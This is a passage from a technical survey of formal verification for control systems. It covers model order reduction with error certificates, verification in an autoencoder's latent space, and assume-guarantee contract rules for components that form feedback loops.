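Some systems do not have a good low-dimensional subspace at all. The Kolmogorov n-width measures this. The "n" in the name is the dimension of the subspace, written $k$ here. For a set $M$ of possible states, the width is

$$d_k(M) = \min_{\dim V = k}\; \max_{u \in M}\; \min_{v \in V} \|u - v\| ,$$

with infimum and supremum in place of minimum and maximum where these don't exist. It is the worst error that remains after choosing the best possible $k$-dimensional subspace. No method that rebuilds states from a linear subspace can have a smaller worst-case error, however many snapshots it uses.

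For many diffusion problems, the width falls very quickly. For example, in a rod of length 1 with diffusivity 1 and both ends held at zero, diffusion multiplies the $j$-th sine wave in the temperature profile by $e^{-j^2\pi^2 t}$ by time $t$. After 0.1 time units, the first three sine waves describe the profile with an error of at most $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ times the size of the initial profile.

By contrast, the width for a moving jump shrinks only in proportion to $k^{-1/2}$. Let $M$ contain the profiles on $[0,1]$ that equal 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right of it. Divide the interval into $2k$ equal pieces and consider the $2k$ functions that equal 1 on one piece and 0 elsewhere. These functions are orthogonal, so any $k$-dimensional subspace is at a distance of $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ or more from at least one of them. That function is the difference of two profiles in $M$, so at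 least one of those profiles has an error of $1/(4\sqrt{k})$ or more. Functions that are constant on each of $k$ equal pieces achieve a worst-case error of $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which matches this lower bound up to a factor of 2. Greif and Urban proved that the width for wave equations with a jump in the initial state also decays only at about this rate.

Reducing the error to 0.01 therefore takes a linear subspace of at least 625 dimensions. Yet a single number, the position of the jump, describes every profile in $M$ exactly. The profiles form a curve, but no low-dimensional linear subspace stays close to all of it, which is a reason to use nonlinear coordinates.

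### Verification in an autoencoder's latent space

An autoencoder learns such coordinates. Its encoder, a neural network, compresses a state $x$ into a short vector $z$, and its decoder tries to recover $x$ from $z$. The vectors $z$ lie in the latent space. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses this space to check whether an unknown discrete-time system reaches a goal region while avoiding unsafe ones. The method starts from independent, noise-free samples, each consisting of a state and its successor.

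Compression can map several states to the same latent vector $z$, and their successors may have different latent vectors. Even with perfect learning, $z$ therefore determines only a set $g(z)$ of possible next latent vectors. Reed and colleagues add a hidden coordinate that distinguishes states with the same $z$, then fit a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives each prediction with an uncertainty $\sigma$. The prediction error is at most $B\sigma$, where $B$ bounds how rough the true function can be. The predictions for all values of the hidden coordinate, each widened by this error bound, form a set that contains $g(z)$.

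Reed and colleagues then divide the latent space into a grid of cells and draw a transition from each cell to every cell that the next latent vector might enter. A model checker, a program that examines all paths through such a graph, finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal safely. To map an unsafe region into the latent space, the method encodes random points from the region, takes their convex hull and enlarges the hull until it contains the whole encoded region with high probability.

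If the model checker accepts a cell, every original state that the encoder maps into that cell satisfies the requirement, with at least 99.99% confidence in the experiments. This confidence applies to the random points used to map the regions, not to the share of runs that are safe, and it does not cover a wrong value of $B$. Deriving $B$ requires a Lipschitz constant for the unknown system. If the engineer estimates that constant from samples, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

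The largest test used a robot that a neural network steers past obstacles using 24 distance readings. The encoder reduced these readings and the robot's position, 26 variables in total, to two. The analysis took nearly two hours and verified about 48% of the latent space by area, which need not equal 48% of the starting states. Near one obstacle, a safe and an unsafe trajectory began in the same cell, so the method could not accept that cell. The theory also assumes continuous dynamics, which this example probably does not have, because a distance reading jumps when its beam moves past the edge of an obstacle.

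In one of the smaller tests, a six-variable example with no obstacle, the latent analysis verified everything. After 3,064 seconds, a grid on the original six variables had verified only the states already in the goal.

### Simulation functions from data

If the system has a control input, feedback can make it follow a reduced-order model. The two models then receive different inputs, $u$ for the original and $\hat u$ for the reduced one. In this setting a simulation function $S(x, \hat x) \ge 0$ has to satisfy two conditions, with positive constants $\alpha$, $\kappa$, $\rho$ and a constant $\eta \ge 0$. The first is

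$$\alpha\,|y - \hat y|^2 \le S(x, \hat x).$$

The second is that for all $x$, $\hat x$ and $\hat u$ there is an input $u$ such that

$$\dot S \le -\kappa S + \rho\,|\hat u|^2 + \eta .$$

The second condition makes $S$ decrease whenever it exceeds $(\rho|\hat u|^2 + \eta)/\kappa$. Combining this with the first gives a bound that holds at every instant and does not grow with time:

$$|y - \hat y| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S(0)}{\alpha} + \frac{\rho\,|\hat u|_{\max}^2 + \eta}{\alpha\kappa}} .$$

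The rule that computes $u$ from $x$, $\hat x$ and $\hat u$ is part of the result. The literature calls it an interface function, but "tracking rule" is a clearer name because the rule is unrelated to a component's interface. An engineer designs a controller for the small model, and the tracking rule converts the controller's commands into inputs for the real system.

*Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* constructs all of this for a linear system $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with unknown $A$ and $B$. An experiment records states, inputs and state derivatives in matrices $X_0$, $U_0$ and $X_1$, so that $X_1 = AX_0 + BU_0$. Any matrix $Q$ with $X_0Q = I$ then gives

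$$X_1 Q = A + B\,(U_0 Q).$$

The right-hand side is the system under the feedback gain $F = U_0Q$. The recordings therefore show how the system would behave under this feedback, and a solver can search for a $Q$ that makes it stable. The search also produces a positive definite matrix $P$ for measuring distance. A second recording with zero input determines $A$, and $B$ follows from the difference. The last step finds matrices $\Theta$ and $\Xi$ with

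$$A\Theta + B\Xi = \Theta\hat A .$$

This means that if the full system starts at $\Theta\hat x$ and receives the input $\Xi\hat x$, it moves exactly as the small model does when $\hat u = 0$. The simulation function is $(x - \Theta\hat x)^\top P\,(x - \Theta\hat x)$. A system without inputs must satisfy $A\Theta = \Theta\hat A$, so the columns of $\Theta$ must span a subspace that is invariant under $A$.

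The method reduced five test systems, the largest from 25 variables to 2, in under 0.7 seconds each. For a motor reduced from five variables to one, the paper gives an error bound of 0.73, but its formula omits the square root, and the correct value is 2.70. The safety requirement is that three of the variables stay within intervals 0.4 or 0.5 wide. Both bounds are larger than these widths, so shrinking the intervals by either one leaves no safe set. The only evidence for safety is that the motor stayed within the intervals in 30 simulated runs.

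Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data*, extend the construction to nonlinear systems using only one recording. They assume that the engineer can measure every state variable and list all nonlinear terms that may appear in the equations, but need not know their coefficients. The method also requires a bound on the total energy of the noise in the derivatives and, if the list is incomplete, a bound on the missing terms. The solver then finds a simulation function that is valid for every system consistent with the recording and these assumptions. Its running time grows roughly as the 6.5th power of the length of the list, which limits the list to a few hundred terms.

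Their first test is a chain of 20 inverter gates, which they reduced to a single variable. The first gate's state must stay between $-1$ and 2. Tightening these limits by the error bound of 2.51 would give the reduced-order model a lower limit of 1.51 and an upper limit of $-0.51$, and no value can satisfy both. Here too, the evidence for safety is a set of 50 simulated runs.

Better data would not solve the problem, because even without noise, and with the other constants unchanged, the bound would still be about 2.2. The constant $\eta$ is 1.52, of which 1.19 comes from the nonlinear terms of 19 gates. Feedback cannot cancel these terms because the only input acts on the first gate. The bound also covers all 20 variables at once, while the requirement concerns only one. In the second test, with 12 variables reduced to 2, the bound is 1.63.

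Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) obtain a much smaller bound in *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control*, using a later version of the method for linear discrete-time systems with disturbances. From 20 samples they reduced a six-variable system to two variables with an error of at most 0.0436. The system's position has to reach a target and avoid obstacles, and the small model can place it anywhere between $-3$ and 3 on each axis. Enlarging the obstacles by 0.0436 to allow for the error would therefore take up little of that space. The disturbances were tiny, at most 0.0015, and there were no nonlinear terms to cancel. Computing time grows as about $n^{6.5}$, so doubling the number of variables multiplies it by about 90.

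### Deterministic, probabilistic and missing guarantees

The assumptions matter as much as the type of guarantee. Engineers cannot confirm from a recording that a list of nonlinear terms is complete or that a function is smooth between the sampled states, so they have to justify such assumptions from their knowledge of the system.

| Method | Guarantee | What it assumes | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
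| Proper orthogonal decomposition, error checked on samples | none | simulations are representative | n/a |
| Boreale and Collodi | deterministic | known equations | 2 variables |
| Asadi and Sharma | deterministic | known equations, measured state, no disturbances | 160 → at most 32 |
| *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* | deterministic | linear system, measured state, exact data | 25 → 2 |
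| Samari and colleagues, nonlinear | deterministic | measured state, listed nonlinear terms, bounded noise | 20 → 1 |
| Samari and colleagues, discrete-time | deterministic | linear system, measured state, bounded disturbances | 6 → 2 |
| Reed and colleagues | probabilistic, at least 99.99% confidence | continuous dynamics, known bound on roughness, independent exact samples | 26 → 2 |

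## Assume-guarantee rules and circular reasoning

A verifier that checks each component separately needs a proof rule to justify conclusions about the whole system. Some rules that look obviously correct are unsound when components depend on each other in a loop, as rooms arranged in a ring do.

### The two-component rule

The basic statement is the triple $\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle P\rangle$, made of an assumption $A$, a component $M$ and a property $P$. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, define it as true if every system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The simplest rule for two components is

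$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad\qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1 \,\|\, M_2\; \langle P\rangle}$$

Here $M_1 \,\|\, M_2$ is the system in which both components run together, and "true" means there is no assumption. For example, $M_1$ could be a building that stays safe as long as its boiler's water is between 50 and 60 °C, and $M_2$ could be the boiler, which keeps its water in that range whatever the building does.

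The proof applies the second premise first. Every system that contains $M_2$ satisfies $A$, so $M_1 \,\|\, M_2$ satisfies $A$. Since it also contains $M_1$, it satisfies $P$ by the first premise.

The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever $M_1 \,\|\, M_2$ satisfies $P$, some assumption makes both premises true. One such assumption is $M_2$ itself, but then checking the first premise is the same as solving the original problem. The rule saves work only if $A$ is much simpler than $M_2$ and still strong enough to prove $P$.

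Every finite-state $M_1$ has a weakest assumption, which allows exactly the environments in which $P$ holds. If $M_2$ violates this assumption, the whole system violates $P$, so a verifier can use the same two checks to refute $P$. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe algorithms that learn such assumptions.

### Contracts as sets of behaviours

Engineers often want to compare and combine specifications before they have any components. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) provides an algebra of contracts for doing this. The algebra also covers continuous-time models. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) gives the algebra's main operations as set formulas.

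Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all conceivable behaviours of the whole system. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of subsets of $\mathcal M$, and a component satisfies it if each of its behaviours that lies in $A$ also lies in $G$. Behaviours outside $A$ are unrestricted, so the contract keeps its meaning if they are added to the guarantee:

$$G \;\longrightarrow\; G \cup (\mathcal M \setminus A).$$

This step is called saturation. Without it, two contracts that permit the same components could have different guarantees, and comparing the sets would be misleading.

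A saturated contract $(A_2, G_2)$ refines $(A_1, G_1)$ if it assumes less and guarantees more:

$$A_2 \supseteq A_1, \qquad G_2 \subseteq G_1 .$$

Any component that satisfies the refined contract can then replace one that satisfies the original. For example, the original contract for the rooms in the ring assumes that their neighbours stay between 16 and 24 °C, but the rooms can tolerate a wider range. A room at 16 °C with its heater on still warms slightly when both neighbours are at 13.5 °C, and a room at 24 °C with its heater off still cools when they are at 25.2 °C. The rooms therefore satisfy a refined contract that assumes only 13.5 to 25.2 °C and guarantees the same 16 to 24 °C.

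The composition of two saturated contracts is the strongest contract that any two components satisfying them are sure to meet together:

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \,\cup\, \big(\mathcal M \setminus (G_1 \cap G_2)\big).$$

The last term adds the behaviours that the components can never produce together. The environment doesn't have to prevent these, so one component's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption.

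### Why circular reasoning fails

Suppose two components copy each other's output without delay, so that $x = y$. The statements "if $y$ is 1, then $x$ is 1" and "if $x$ is 1, then $y$ is 1" are both true, but they don't imply that $x$ and $y$ are 1, because $x = y = 0$ also satisfies them.

The set formulas handle this case correctly. The saturated guarantees are "$x = 1$ or $y = 0$" and "$y = 1$ or $x = 0$", and their intersection contains the pairs $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The assumption of the composition contains every pair except $(0,0)$. The composed contract therefore guarantees only that either both values are 1 or both are 0, so the verifier must rule out $(0,0)$ in some other way.

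Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when local contracts of this kind imply the global property. Their condition uses a graph with an arrow from component $D$ to component $C$ whenever some possible behaviour of $D$ would violate $C$'s assumption. The contracts imply the global property if and only if each component's guarantee implies the assumptions that others make about it and the graph has no cycle. If there is a cycle, every component on it can break its guarantee in the same behaviour without violating its contract, because each component violates the next one's assumption.

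Regrouping components can create a cycle. Suppose component 2 relies on component 1, and component 4 relies on component 3. If an engineer merges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the two groups rely on each other.

The arrows in the ring of rooms form a cycle, so the contracts alone cannot prove the building safe. The theorem treats each behaviour as a complete trajectory and uses no information about how the components produce it. The proof for the ring used such information, namely that temperatures change continuously and that a room's temperature moves back into the allowed range when it reaches a limit.

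### Induction over time steps

Adding a one-step delay fixes the copying example. Let $x_{t+1} = y_t$ and $y_{t+1} = x_t$, with $x_0 = y_0 = 1$. If $y$ is 1 up to step $t$, then $x$ is 1 up to step $t+1$, so the guarantee covers one more step than the assumption. The same holds with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. Since both values are 1 at step 0, they are 1 at every step by induction.

Only one component in each cycle needs this extra step. For example, suppose $y$ copies $x$ immediately and $x$ copies $y$ with a one-step delay. If both guarantees hold through step $t$, the delayed component's guarantee also holds at step $t+1$, and so the immediate component's does too. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) uses the one-step delay to justify circular contracts for discrete-time linear networks in which every subsystem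 may affect every other.

The argument works only for safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite moment. Suppose each of two robots guarantees that it will eventually move if the other eventually moves. Both can satisfy their contracts by standing still forever. Induction cannot rule out this outcome because there is no first step at which anything goes wrong.

### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no next step, and a guarantee can fail immediately after the last instant at which everything was fine. Consider two components that both start at zero:

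$$\dot x_1 = \sqrt{x_2}, \qquad \dot x_2 = \sqrt{x_1}.$$

Each component satisfies the contract "if the other stays at zero, I stay at zero". Yet the pair can also follow $x_1 = x_2 = t^2/4$, because the derivative $t/2$ equals the square root of $t^2/4$. Both contracts hold, but both variables grow without limit. The example is adapted from *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021), where a single component of this kind receives its own output as input.

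A circular argument can fail even when the output at each instant depends only on earlier inputs. Here $x_1(t)$ is the integral of $\sqrt{x_2}$ up to time $t$, so it does not depend on $x_2(t)$, but the circular argument still fails.

Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of satisfying a contract. Let $w$ be a component's input and $y$ its output. Weak satisfaction means that if $w$ meets the assumption on $[0,t]$, then $y$ meets the guarantee on $[0,t]$. For strong satisfaction, $y$ must meet the guarantee at time 0, and for every trajectory and every $t$,

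$$w \text{ meets } A \text{ on } [0,t] \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{there is a } \delta > 0 \text{ such that } y \text{ meets } G \text{ on } [0,t+\delta].$$

The time margin $\delta$ may depend on the trajectory and on $t$. The square-root component fails this test. If its input is zero up to time $t$ and positive afterward, its output becomes positive immediately after $t$, so no positive $\delta$ works.

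When components form cycles, the main theorem requires four things:

- Every component satisfies its contract at least weakly, and every cycle contains at least one component that satisfies it strongly.
- The output guarantees of a component's neighbours imply its assumption.
- Each output guarantee is closed in time, meaning that if it holds at every moment before $t$, it also holds at $t$.
- If an external input, such as the weather, meets its assumption over some period, it also meets it over every shorter period from the same start.

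The proof is by contradiction. Let $T$ be the latest time up to which all guarantees hold. They also hold at $T$ itself because they are closed in time. The guarantee of the strongly satisfying component in each cycle therefore holds until $T + \delta$. The next component's assumption then holds until $T + \delta$, so its guarantee does too, and so on around the cycle. All guarantees thus hold beyond $T$, which contradicts the choice of $T$.

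Saoud and colleagues return to a component that copies its input to show why the guarantees have to be closed. Suppose it assumes its input lies strictly between $-1$ and 1 and guarantees the same for its output. If the signals are continuous, the component satisfies this contract strongly, since a value below 1 remains below 1 for a short while. But when its output is fed back as its input, any continuous signal that starts at zero is a solution, including $x(t) = t$, which reaches 1 at time 1. The margin $\delta$ shrinks to zero as the signal approaches the limit. With the closed range from $-1$ to 1, the component no longer satisfies the contract strongly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

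### Obtaining the time margin

A delay gives a component strong satisfaction directly. If the first square-root component passes on its output with a delay of $d$, the second receives zero at least until time $d$. The second component's output is therefore zero until then, so the first component's state also stays at zero, and the second receives zero for another $d$. Periodic sampling has a similar effect, with $\delta$ equal to the time until the next sample.

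*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine et al., 2026) uses sampling to connect a planner to a continuous-time controller. The planner measures the state at the start of each interval and holds its command constant until the next, so the command never depends on what the controller does later in the same interval. The correctness proof is by induction over intervals.

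An engineer can also leave the components unchanged and slightly widen the assumptions in their contracts. Saoud and colleagues prove that if the inputs are continuous and the output starts within its guarantee, weak satisfaction under the wider assumption implies strong satisfaction under the original one. The input needs time to cross the extra margin, and the guarantee holds in the meantime.

The rooms have this slack because each tolerates neighbours between 13.5 and 25.2 °C but assumes they stay between 16 and 24 °C. If no temperature can change faster than 2.4 °C per hour, a neighbour takes at least half an hour to cross the smaller margin of 1.2 °C, so $\delta$ can be half an hour at every instant. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this uniform strong satisfaction. With a fixed $\delta$, ordinary induction in steps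 of that length extends the guarantee to any later time.

*Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) gives a test based on a component's equations. The component strongly satisfies its contract if the safe set is closed, the equations are locally Lipschitz, and the component stays safe under small enough perturbations.

Some systems need no slack at all. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough for any network, cycles included, if the equations and output maps are Lipschitz, the input sets are closed and bounded, and each contract keeps signals within fixed sets. For example, consider

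$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - x_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

with both variables starting between 0 and $b$. When both equal $b$, neither moves inwards, so the argument used for the rooms doesn't apply, but the variables still cannot leave the interval. If some variable were a small distance $d$ outside, a Lipschitz system could increase that distance at a rate of at most $Ld$ for some constant $L$, and a distance that starts at zero and grows at such a rate stays at zero. The square-root system can increase it at the rate $\sqrt d$, which permits the escape along $t^2/4$.

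This theorem covers the building between switches, but not systems with arbitrary jumps. Square roots are also common in engineering models, such as the equation for a tank that drains through a hole, so a verifier should check the Lipschitz condition before relying on the theorem.

### Components that jump

A hybrid component can jump several times at the same instant. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) therefore describes each moment by a pair $(t, j)$, where $t$ is the elapsed time and $j$ is the number of jumps so far. Components may jump at different moments, so comparing them requires first merging their jump counts into a shared one. If one component jumps at time 0.5 and another jumps once at time 1 and twice at time 1.5, the shared timeline has four jumps.

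Strong satisfaction now has two cases. If the input has met its assumption up to $(t, j)$ and the system jumps next, the output must still meet its guarantee after the jump. If the system flows instead, the output must meet the guarantee for some further time $\delta > 0$. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that, when guarantees are closed, strong satisfaction is enough for a component that feeds back on itself.

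When outputs can jump, a small amount of slack is no longer enough in general. If an output can jump by up to $\beta$, their conversion from weak to strong satisfaction enlarges the output guarantee by more than $\beta$, and the enlarged set must still fit inside the assumption. In the ring, temperatures are continuous, so any positive margin would be enough. If the rooms instead exchanged readings that could jump by 2 °C, the available margin of 1.2 °C would be too small for this conversion, and the verifier would need a more detailed argument about the jumps.

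*Hybrid I/O Automata* (Lynch, Segala and colleagues) addresses instantaneous dependence in the definition of a component. A hybrid input/output automaton divides both its variables and its discrete actions into input, output and internal ones. It must accept every input action in every state. When it jumps, its new internal and output values may not restrict the new values of its inputs. This prevents two components from resetting themselves to each other's new values, which would recreate the $x = y$ problem at a single instant.

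One automaton implements another if every externally visible behaviour of the first is also a behaviour of the second. Lynch and colleagues prove that if $M_1$ implements $M_2$, then $M_1 \,\|\, B$ implements $M_2 \,\|\, B$ for every compatible $B$. A verifier can therefore replace a component with a simpler one that allows more behaviours, prove the resulting system safe, and conclude that the original system is also safe.

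Frehse, Han and Krogh extended assume-guarantee reasoning for these automata in 2004 by over-approximating the continuous signals that the components exchange. In the ring, for instance, one could let a neighbour's temperature take any value between 16 and 24 °C at any time, even though a real room cannot jump between them. This is sound because every real temperature curve is still allowed, but it loses information, such as the fact that both neighbours cool down together on a cold night.

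Components of a hybrid system can also run one after another, for example when a robot drives to a shelf and then picks up a box. Henzinger, Minea and Prabhu (2001), in *Assume-guarantee reasoning for hierarchical hybrid systems*, allow sequential and parallel composition to be nested in any order. An assumption restricts the inputs of a component that runs in parallel and the starting states of a component that runs after another. The paper illustrates the method with two cooperating robots.

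### Induction over messages

When components share no continuous signals and interact only through messages, the proof can proceed message by message. *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) provides a logic with proof rules for such systems. Its central formula means that a component's commitment holds after each message, provided the assumption held before each one. The order of the messages provides the extra step that circular reasoning needs.

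In their example, one car follows another. The leader drives at a speed between 0 and $V$ and sends its position at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It also sends its speed, but those messages may get lost. If a position update shows a distance $d$ of at most $\varepsilon V$, the follower chooses a speed below $d/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ second and $V = 30$ metres per second, a distance of 20 metres limits the follower to less than 20 metres per second. The follower therefore cannot reach the leader's last known position before the next update, so it cannot hit the leader even if the leader stops immediately.

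The follower also has to ignore some speed messages. Suppose it is 20 metres behind and receives a message that the leader is driving at 30 metres per second. Matching that speed would be safe while the leader kept going, but if the leader braked and the message about it got lost, the follower could crash before the next position update. The follower's controller therefore adopts the leader's speed only if the last known distance was greater than $\varepsilon V$.

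### Components that block time

All these rules apply only to behaviours that exist in the composed model. If a component's model has no behaviour for certain inputs, the composition has none for them either, and the verifier may prove a dangerous system safe. Suppose an engineer models a room only for neighbouring rooms of at most 24 °C, so that its trajectories end when a neighbour gets hotter. In the composed model no neighbour ever exceeds 24 °C, however badly its thermostat works, even though the real room cannot prevent its neighbour from overheating.

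Time can also stop in a composed system even when every component works properly alone. Saoud and colleagues give the example of a component with $\dot x = w$, output $x^2$ and initial state 1. It runs forever if its input is constant, for example. Connecting its output to its input gives $\dot x = x^2$, whose solution $1/(1-t)$ grows to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. A safety proof for this loop covers only times before $t = 1$, because the model has no behaviour from then on.

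Discrete actions can cause the same problem. If two components each answer a message immediately, either can let time pass once the messages stop, but together they exchange infinitely many messages at a single instant. A fixed minimum delay before each answer solves this.

Lynch and colleagues call an automaton feasible if every finite execution can continue for unlimited time, but composition can destroy this property. They therefore require a stronger condition called receptiveness, which means that the component must be able to let time advance to infinity whatever inputs the environment supplies. They define receptiveness through a game in which the component tries to build an infinite execution without infinitely many jumps in a finite time, while the environment tries to prevent this. Under certain compatibility conditions, a composition of receptive automata is also receptive.

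The guarantees in the theorems of Saoud and colleagues and of Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud hold for as long as a trajectory exists, even if it doesn't last forever. A verifier therefore has to show separately that the composed model accepts all real inputs and lets time advance.

### Correct systems that a rule cannot prove safe

Completeness is harder to achieve for circular rules than for the basic rule. Suppose two components pass a single token back and forth according to $x_{t+1} = y_t$ and $y_{t+1} = x_t$, starting with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. They never hold the token at the same time, but a contract that gives each component a fixed set of permitted values cannot prove this. Each variable takes both values over time, so the contract must permit 0 and 1 for both, which allows $x = y = 1$.

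The proof works if the contracts can also refer to the step number. One component guarantees that $x$ is 1 exactly at even steps, and the other guarantees that $y$ is 1 exactly at odd steps. If either guarantee holds up to step $t$, the other holds at step $t+1$. Together, the guarantees imply that the two components never hold the token at the same step.

Namjoshi and Trefler showed in 2000 that established circular rules were incomplete, and that adding auxiliary assertions of this kind can make them complete. Maier proved in 2003 that no compositional circular rule can be both sound and complete, where "compositional" means that the rule never requires checking the composed system. His definition is narrow enough to exclude Namjoshi and Trefler's complete rule.

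A failed search for contracts is not evidence that a system is unsafe. The engineer can try adding a clock, a counter or a relation between variables to the contracts. The engineer can also merge the two components, but the merged component has more variables and takes longer to verify.

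## Computing contracts that fit together

The proof rules in the previous section start from given contracts, and somebody has to find those contracts first. They depend on each other: if one component's guarantee gets looser, its neighbours have to tolerate more, so their guarantees may get looser too. Two coupled variables are enough to show when this process settles and when it doesn't:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + a\,x_2 + d_1, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + b\,x_1 + d_2 .$$

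Both variables start at zero, and the disturbances $d_1$ and $d_2$ can vary freely between $-1$ and 1. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the coupling.

### Interval contracts for two components

Component 1 guarantees $|x_1| \le r_1$ on the assumption that $|x_2| \le r_2$, and component 2 does the reverse. When $x_1$ is at its limit $r_1$, it changes at a rate of at most $-r_1 + |a|r_2 + 1$, which must not be positive. The same check for component 2 gives a second inequality:

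$$r_1 \ge |a|\,r_2 + 1, \qquad r_2 \ge |b|\,r_1 + 1 .$$

Any two numbers that satisfy both inequalities prove the bounds, because the equations are Lipschitz and the circular argument is therefore sound. The smallest solution is

$$r_1 = \frac{1+|a|}{1-|ab|}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1+|b|}{1-|ab|} .$$

With $a = b = 0.5$ both limits are 2, and with $a = b = 0.9$ they are 10. Substituting one inequality into the other gives $r_1 \ge |ab|\,r_1 + |a| + 1$, which no finite $r_1$ satisfies once $|ab|$ reaches 1. Whether a contract exists depends only on the product $|ab|$, so one coupling can be strong if the other is weak enough. For $a = 10$ and $b = 0.05$, the limits are 22 and 2.1.

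When both couplings are positive, these contracts are as tight as possible. If both disturbances stay at 1, both variables approach 10 when $a = b = 0.9$, and the sum $x_1 + x_2$ grows forever at a rate of 2 when $a = b = 1$.

### A safe system without an interval contract

Now let $b = -a$, so that $x_2$ pushes $x_1$ up while $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ down. Let $R$ be the distance of the state from the origin. In the derivative of $R^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the coupling terms $2a\,x_1x_2$ and $-2a\,x_1x_2$ cancel, which leaves

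$$\dot R \le -R + \sqrt 2 .$$

Neither variable can therefore exceed $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$, however strong the coupling. The exact worst case is lower and approaches $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ for large $a$.

| $a$ | Smallest interval contract | Real peak if $b = a$ | Real peak if $b = -a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1.26 |
| 1 | none | unlimited | 1.26 |
| 2 | none | unlimited | 1.27 |

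Better arithmetic would not help, because the two inequalities contain only $|a|$ and $|b|$ and so are the same for $b = 1$ and $b = -1$. The system with $a = b = 1$ is unbounded, so a sound rule that uses only magnitudes has to reject both systems. A proof for $b = -a$ needs information beyond the magnitudes.

For this pair, opposite signs of $a$ and $b$ are enough to cancel the coupling terms in the derivative of $|b|x_1^2 + |a|x_2^2$, even when the couplings differ in size. This gives the bound $|x_1| \le \sqrt{1 + |a/b|}$.

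The components' phase shifts also prove stability. Each component delays an oscillation by less than a quarter of a cycle, so together they delay it by less than half a cycle. The loop also inverts the signal, which shifts it by exactly half a cycle. The total shift is therefore less than a full cycle, so the signal never returns in step with itself and cannot build up. Bounding the peak requires a further calculation.

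In longer loops, the signs of the couplings alone are not enough to prove stability. With three such components and couplings of size $a$, one of them negative, the delays can add up to half a cycle, and the loop is stable only for $a < 2$. Interval contracts already fail at $a = 1$, so a proof for $a$ between 1 and 2 has to use the delays as well as the signs.

A third option is a contract about both variables at once, such as $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2$. This disc leaves out the corners of the square that interval contracts describe, where the interval argument fails. At the corner $x_1 = x_2 = r$ with $a = 1$, $x_1$ can rise at a rate of 1 however large $r$ is.

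An engineer can also merge the two components and verify them together. Kanno and colleagues treat the grouping as a design choice, since small groups take less computation to analyse, but the analysis has to treat more of their neighbours' signals as unknown.

### Small-gain conditions and parametric contracts

For a network of $N$ components, the inequalities become

$$r_i \;\ge\; \sum_{j \ne i} \gamma_{ij}\, r_j + c_i ,$$

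where the gain $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount by which each unit of $r_j$ raises the limit on component $i$, and $c_i > 0$ accounts for outside disturbances. Finite limits exist exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix of gains has a magnitude below one. For a single loop, this means that the product of the gains around it is less than one, which is the classical small-gain condition.

If loops overlap, checking them one at a time is not enough. Suppose each of three components is coupled to both others with a gain of 0.6. The product of the gains around any loop is at most 0.36, but the gain matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.2. If all three components have the same limit $r$, the requirement is $r \ge 1.2\,r + c$, which cannot be met for positive $r$ and $c$.

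The ring of rooms narrowly passes the test. With the heaters off, a room's two neighbours together have a gain of $0.2/0.21 = 0.95$. If the outdoor temperature varies by 1 °C either way, the smallest contract allows each room's temperature to vary by 1 °C either way too.

Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017) extended the small-gain condition to other properties in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. A parametric contract is a family of contracts, one for each value of a parameter $p$. If the input meets the assumption for $p$, the output meets the guarantee for $\lambda(p)$. In the two-variable example, $p$ is the limit on the neighbour, and $\lambda_1(r_2) = |a|r_2 + 1$.

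The theorem works by going around the loop repeatedly. Take $a = b = 0.5$ and suppose $|x_2|$ never exceeds 100. Then $|x_1|$ is at most 51, so $|x_2|$ is at most 26.5, so $|x_1|$ is at most 14.25, and the bounds converge to 2. The starting bound must be true, or the later ones don't follow. Here a true bound exists over any finite period because the variables stay finite, and the limit of 2 doesn't depend on the length of the period or the starting bound. In general, the theorem requires the parameters to converge and the guarantees to change continuously with them.

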